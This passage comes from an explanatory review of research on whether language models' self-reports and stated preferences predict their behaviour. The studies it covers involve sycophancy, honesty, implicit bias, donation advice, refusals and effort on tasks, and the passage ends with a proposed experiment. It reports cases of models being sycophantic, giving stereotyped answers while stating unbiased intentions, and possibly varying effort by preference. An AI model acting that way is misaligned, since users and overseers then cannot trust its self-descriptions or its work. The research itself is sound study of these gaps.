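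log-odds of a persona = b₀ + b × score + controls

The score is in standard deviations, so each additional standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^b. In their headline result for the agreeable persona, b was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness, which multiplies the odds by about 52. For sycophancy it was 0.03, which multiplies them by 1.03 and was not statistically significant. Across three ways of writing the prompts, the coefficients were as follows:

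| Persona | Self-report of the trait | Behaviour in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first regression included all six trait scores and the second included only one behavioural score. But this difference is unlikely to explain such a large contrast. The personas clearly changed what the models reported about themselves but had little effect on these two tasks.

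The results don't rule out that the personas affected other behaviour. A prompt that describes an agreeable character nearly supplies the answers to a questionnaire about agreeableness, but it contains no instruction to abandon a moral judgement when a user disagrees. Han and colleagues expected the agreeable persona to have that effect because agreeableness predicts conformity in people. Training may also affect behaviour more than a prompt does, since the fine-tuned variants in *More Than Just Style* made different decisions.

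Han and colleagues also looked for links between ordinary self-reports and behaviour without special personas, adding tests of honesty and implicit bias. Only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that research on people predicts, which is about chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

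These results for individual models come from comparing runs of the same model with different temperatures, system prompts and random seeds. If a model's agreeableness score hardly changes between runs, it can't predict much about how the model's behavior differs between them. The comparison also doesn't test whether a model with a high score is more sycophantic than one with a low score. Han and colleagues note that they used few tasks and no reasoning models.

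### Asking about the behaviour itself

Broad traits only weakly predict specific acts in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models about the exact behaviour in the task. For a card game, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully, rather than whether it saw itself as cautious. In people, stated intentions of this kind correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

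They tested 11 models on four tasks. In one version, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, and in the other they were in separate conversations. The last column of the table shows how closely behaviour matched between the two versions.

| Task | Prediction, same conversation | Prediction, separate conversations | Match between the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
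| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing even in the same conversation, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the first three tasks. The specific questions predicted behaviour much better in that setting, but for sycophancy the questionnaire had changed the behaviour itself. Models tended to adopt the policy described in the questions while the text was still in the conversation. In one Qwen model, sycophancy with the questionnaire present was almost perfectly inversely correlated with sycophancy without it (−0.96).

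The honesty results are the best evidence for self-reports, because most of the link between self-reports and behaviour remained when the two were measured in separate conversations. For implicit bias, however, models that reported a stronger intention to categorise people without bias gave more stereotyped answers. This link is strong and stable, so a researcher who knew about it could use it to predict behaviour, but anyone who took the self-reports at face value would predict the opposite of what happens.

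Results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations, at about 0.65 each.

Some gap also remains when the questions are written for language models rather than borrowed from human psychology. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 statements about things that language models do, such as refusing too often or adding detail that nobody requested. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Of the traits that emerged from the answers, only verbosity matched the models' behaviour.

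### Advice and refusals

The best evidence that forced choices can predict behaviour comes from Slama and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They asked five unnamed frontier models which of two possible recipients they preferred, covering all 2,556 pairs of 72 recipients, and gave each recipient an Elo score. They then tested the models' behaviour in separate conversations:

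| Behaviour | Correlation with preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advising a user how to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to advise on a recipient | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly to win money for a recipient | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models; zero or negative in the others |

The donation question closely resembles the preference question, since both require a choice between two named recipients. The near-perfect correlations therefore partly show that similar questions get similar answers. But giving advice is a large part of what chatbots do, and the recommendation is what matters to a user who asks where to donate. The prompts also discouraged refusals, so ordinary users would get fewer recommendations.

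Refusals are a more independent test because they don't involve picking a name. Without the special prompts, the software repeated each question until the model answered, up to 100 times, and models needed more attempts for recipients they ranked lower. This doesn't establish that preference caused the refusals, because controversy around an organisation might both lower its ranking and make a model less likely to give advice.

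In the reading test, the model with a correlation of 0.64 had an accuracy of 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and only slightly more, 89.5%, for its most preferred. Such a small effect can produce a high correlation because the correlation measures how closely the ranking of recipients by accuracy follows their ranking by preference, and thousands of questions remove most of the noise. On longer tasks with tools, Slama and colleagues found no significant effect in any model, but they tested only ten recipients per model, so they could have missed a small effect.

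### Effort

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests effort more directly. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations as competition entries. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won, such as saving a given number of lives in a particular country. Each comparison paired an entry written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

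To check that the method could detect a difference in quality, the researchers also tried other changes to the prompt:

| First version compared with second | First version judged better, ties excluded |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well, not urged | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect of preference was small. The models were able to write better entries, since they did so when the prompt urged them to. Larger gaps in utility didn't increase the effect, and neither did reasoning, which the researchers tried on the essays. The last row suggests that the models took the sponsor's promise into account at least when it was harmful.

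In *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a discussion of the study on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that it is hard to make lives depend on an essay while keeping the task realistic. The study's author replied that a more elaborate scenario could reveal what the researcher wants, and models would respond to that. The objection matters because a model that prefers an outcome has a reason to work harder only if the work makes that outcome more likely. A model that doubts the sponsor, or expects extra polish to have little effect on the competition's result, has almost the same incentive in both versions of the task.

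*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a more positive result in a task where the action leads directly to the outcome. The researchers told models to send 0.01 bitcoin to various recipients and counted how many times they tried. The models separately rated how much they liked a donation to each recipient, from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated with the number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Safety training may explain some of the correlation, since it could make models both rate suspicious recipients lower and try fewer times to send them money. Every model refused to send money to a charity linked to Hamas.

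Forced choices can also agree with what models do when nobody gives them a task. Wang and colleagues let 20 models write about anything they liked, and they mostly wrote contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention. The researchers then had a language model write questions that would prompt similar essays, and offered them alongside questions people had posted on Quora. Nearly every model chose to answer the contemplative questions most often. However, the study also found that models prefer well-written questions, so some of this preference may be for the language model's style rather than the subject.

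### Does a mismatch make the stated choice empty?

A stated choice might reflect a general tendency that other influences hide in most tasks, or a learned association between words that affects only the answers to similar questions. Either could produce very consistent choices, so consistency doesn't show which explanation is right.

Preference is only one influence on behaviour, which supports the first reading. A nurse who likes one patient better than another still gives both the correct dose. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful could similarly make them do every task well, whoever benefits. Ability matters too, because a model that misreads a passage will answer incorrectly however much it favours the charity. In the writing competition, urging had an effect, so lack of ability can't be the explanation. But both versions of the prompt asked for a winning entry,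 and that request may have outweighed any preference.

Another possible explanation for the mismatch is poor planning. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) rules this out by looking only at the last round of strategic games, when there are no later moves to consider. The researchers predicted each model's choices from preferences they had estimated from separate questions. The predictions still differed from what the models did, most consistently in how much money the models earned for themselves. A failure to look ahead can't explain this gap, though other differences between playing a game and answering a question might.

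Actions can be as hard to interpret as statements. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), models acting as agents chose which letters to read, and some choices earned coins. The researchers acknowledge that a model might have been collecting coins without weighing them against the content it preferred. They argue that all the models should then have behaved alike, but models might also differ in how well they collect coins.

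The defence of stated choices becomes untestable if instructions can excuse every mismatch. A researcher could test it by varying how much freedom the instructions leave:

1. Measure the model's preferences among, say, 20 charities with forced choices.
2. In separate conversations, give the model an equally difficult job for each charity, such as checking its accounts for errors.
3. Vary the instructions from "check every entry" to "stop whenever you like", and record how many entries the model checks.
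4. Repeat the jobs with an added request to work hard, to confirm that the amount of work can change.

The analysis would estimate

work = b₀ + b₁ × preference + b₂ × freedom + b₃ × preference × freedom

If instructions hide a general preference, b₃ should be positive, because the model would do more for its favourite charities once it was free to stop. If the stated choices don't reflect a real preference, they should make no difference to how much the model does, even with the loosest instructions, although asking it to work hard still makes a difference.

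A positive result could have another cause, such as the model having more information about the charities it prefers. To check this, the researcher could train one copy of the model to reverse its ranking in forced choices, and a control copy on the same questions with shuffled answers. If the first copy then also did more work for its new favourites, the choices and the work would have a common source. Training might instead change only its answers, and not how much work it does for each charity.
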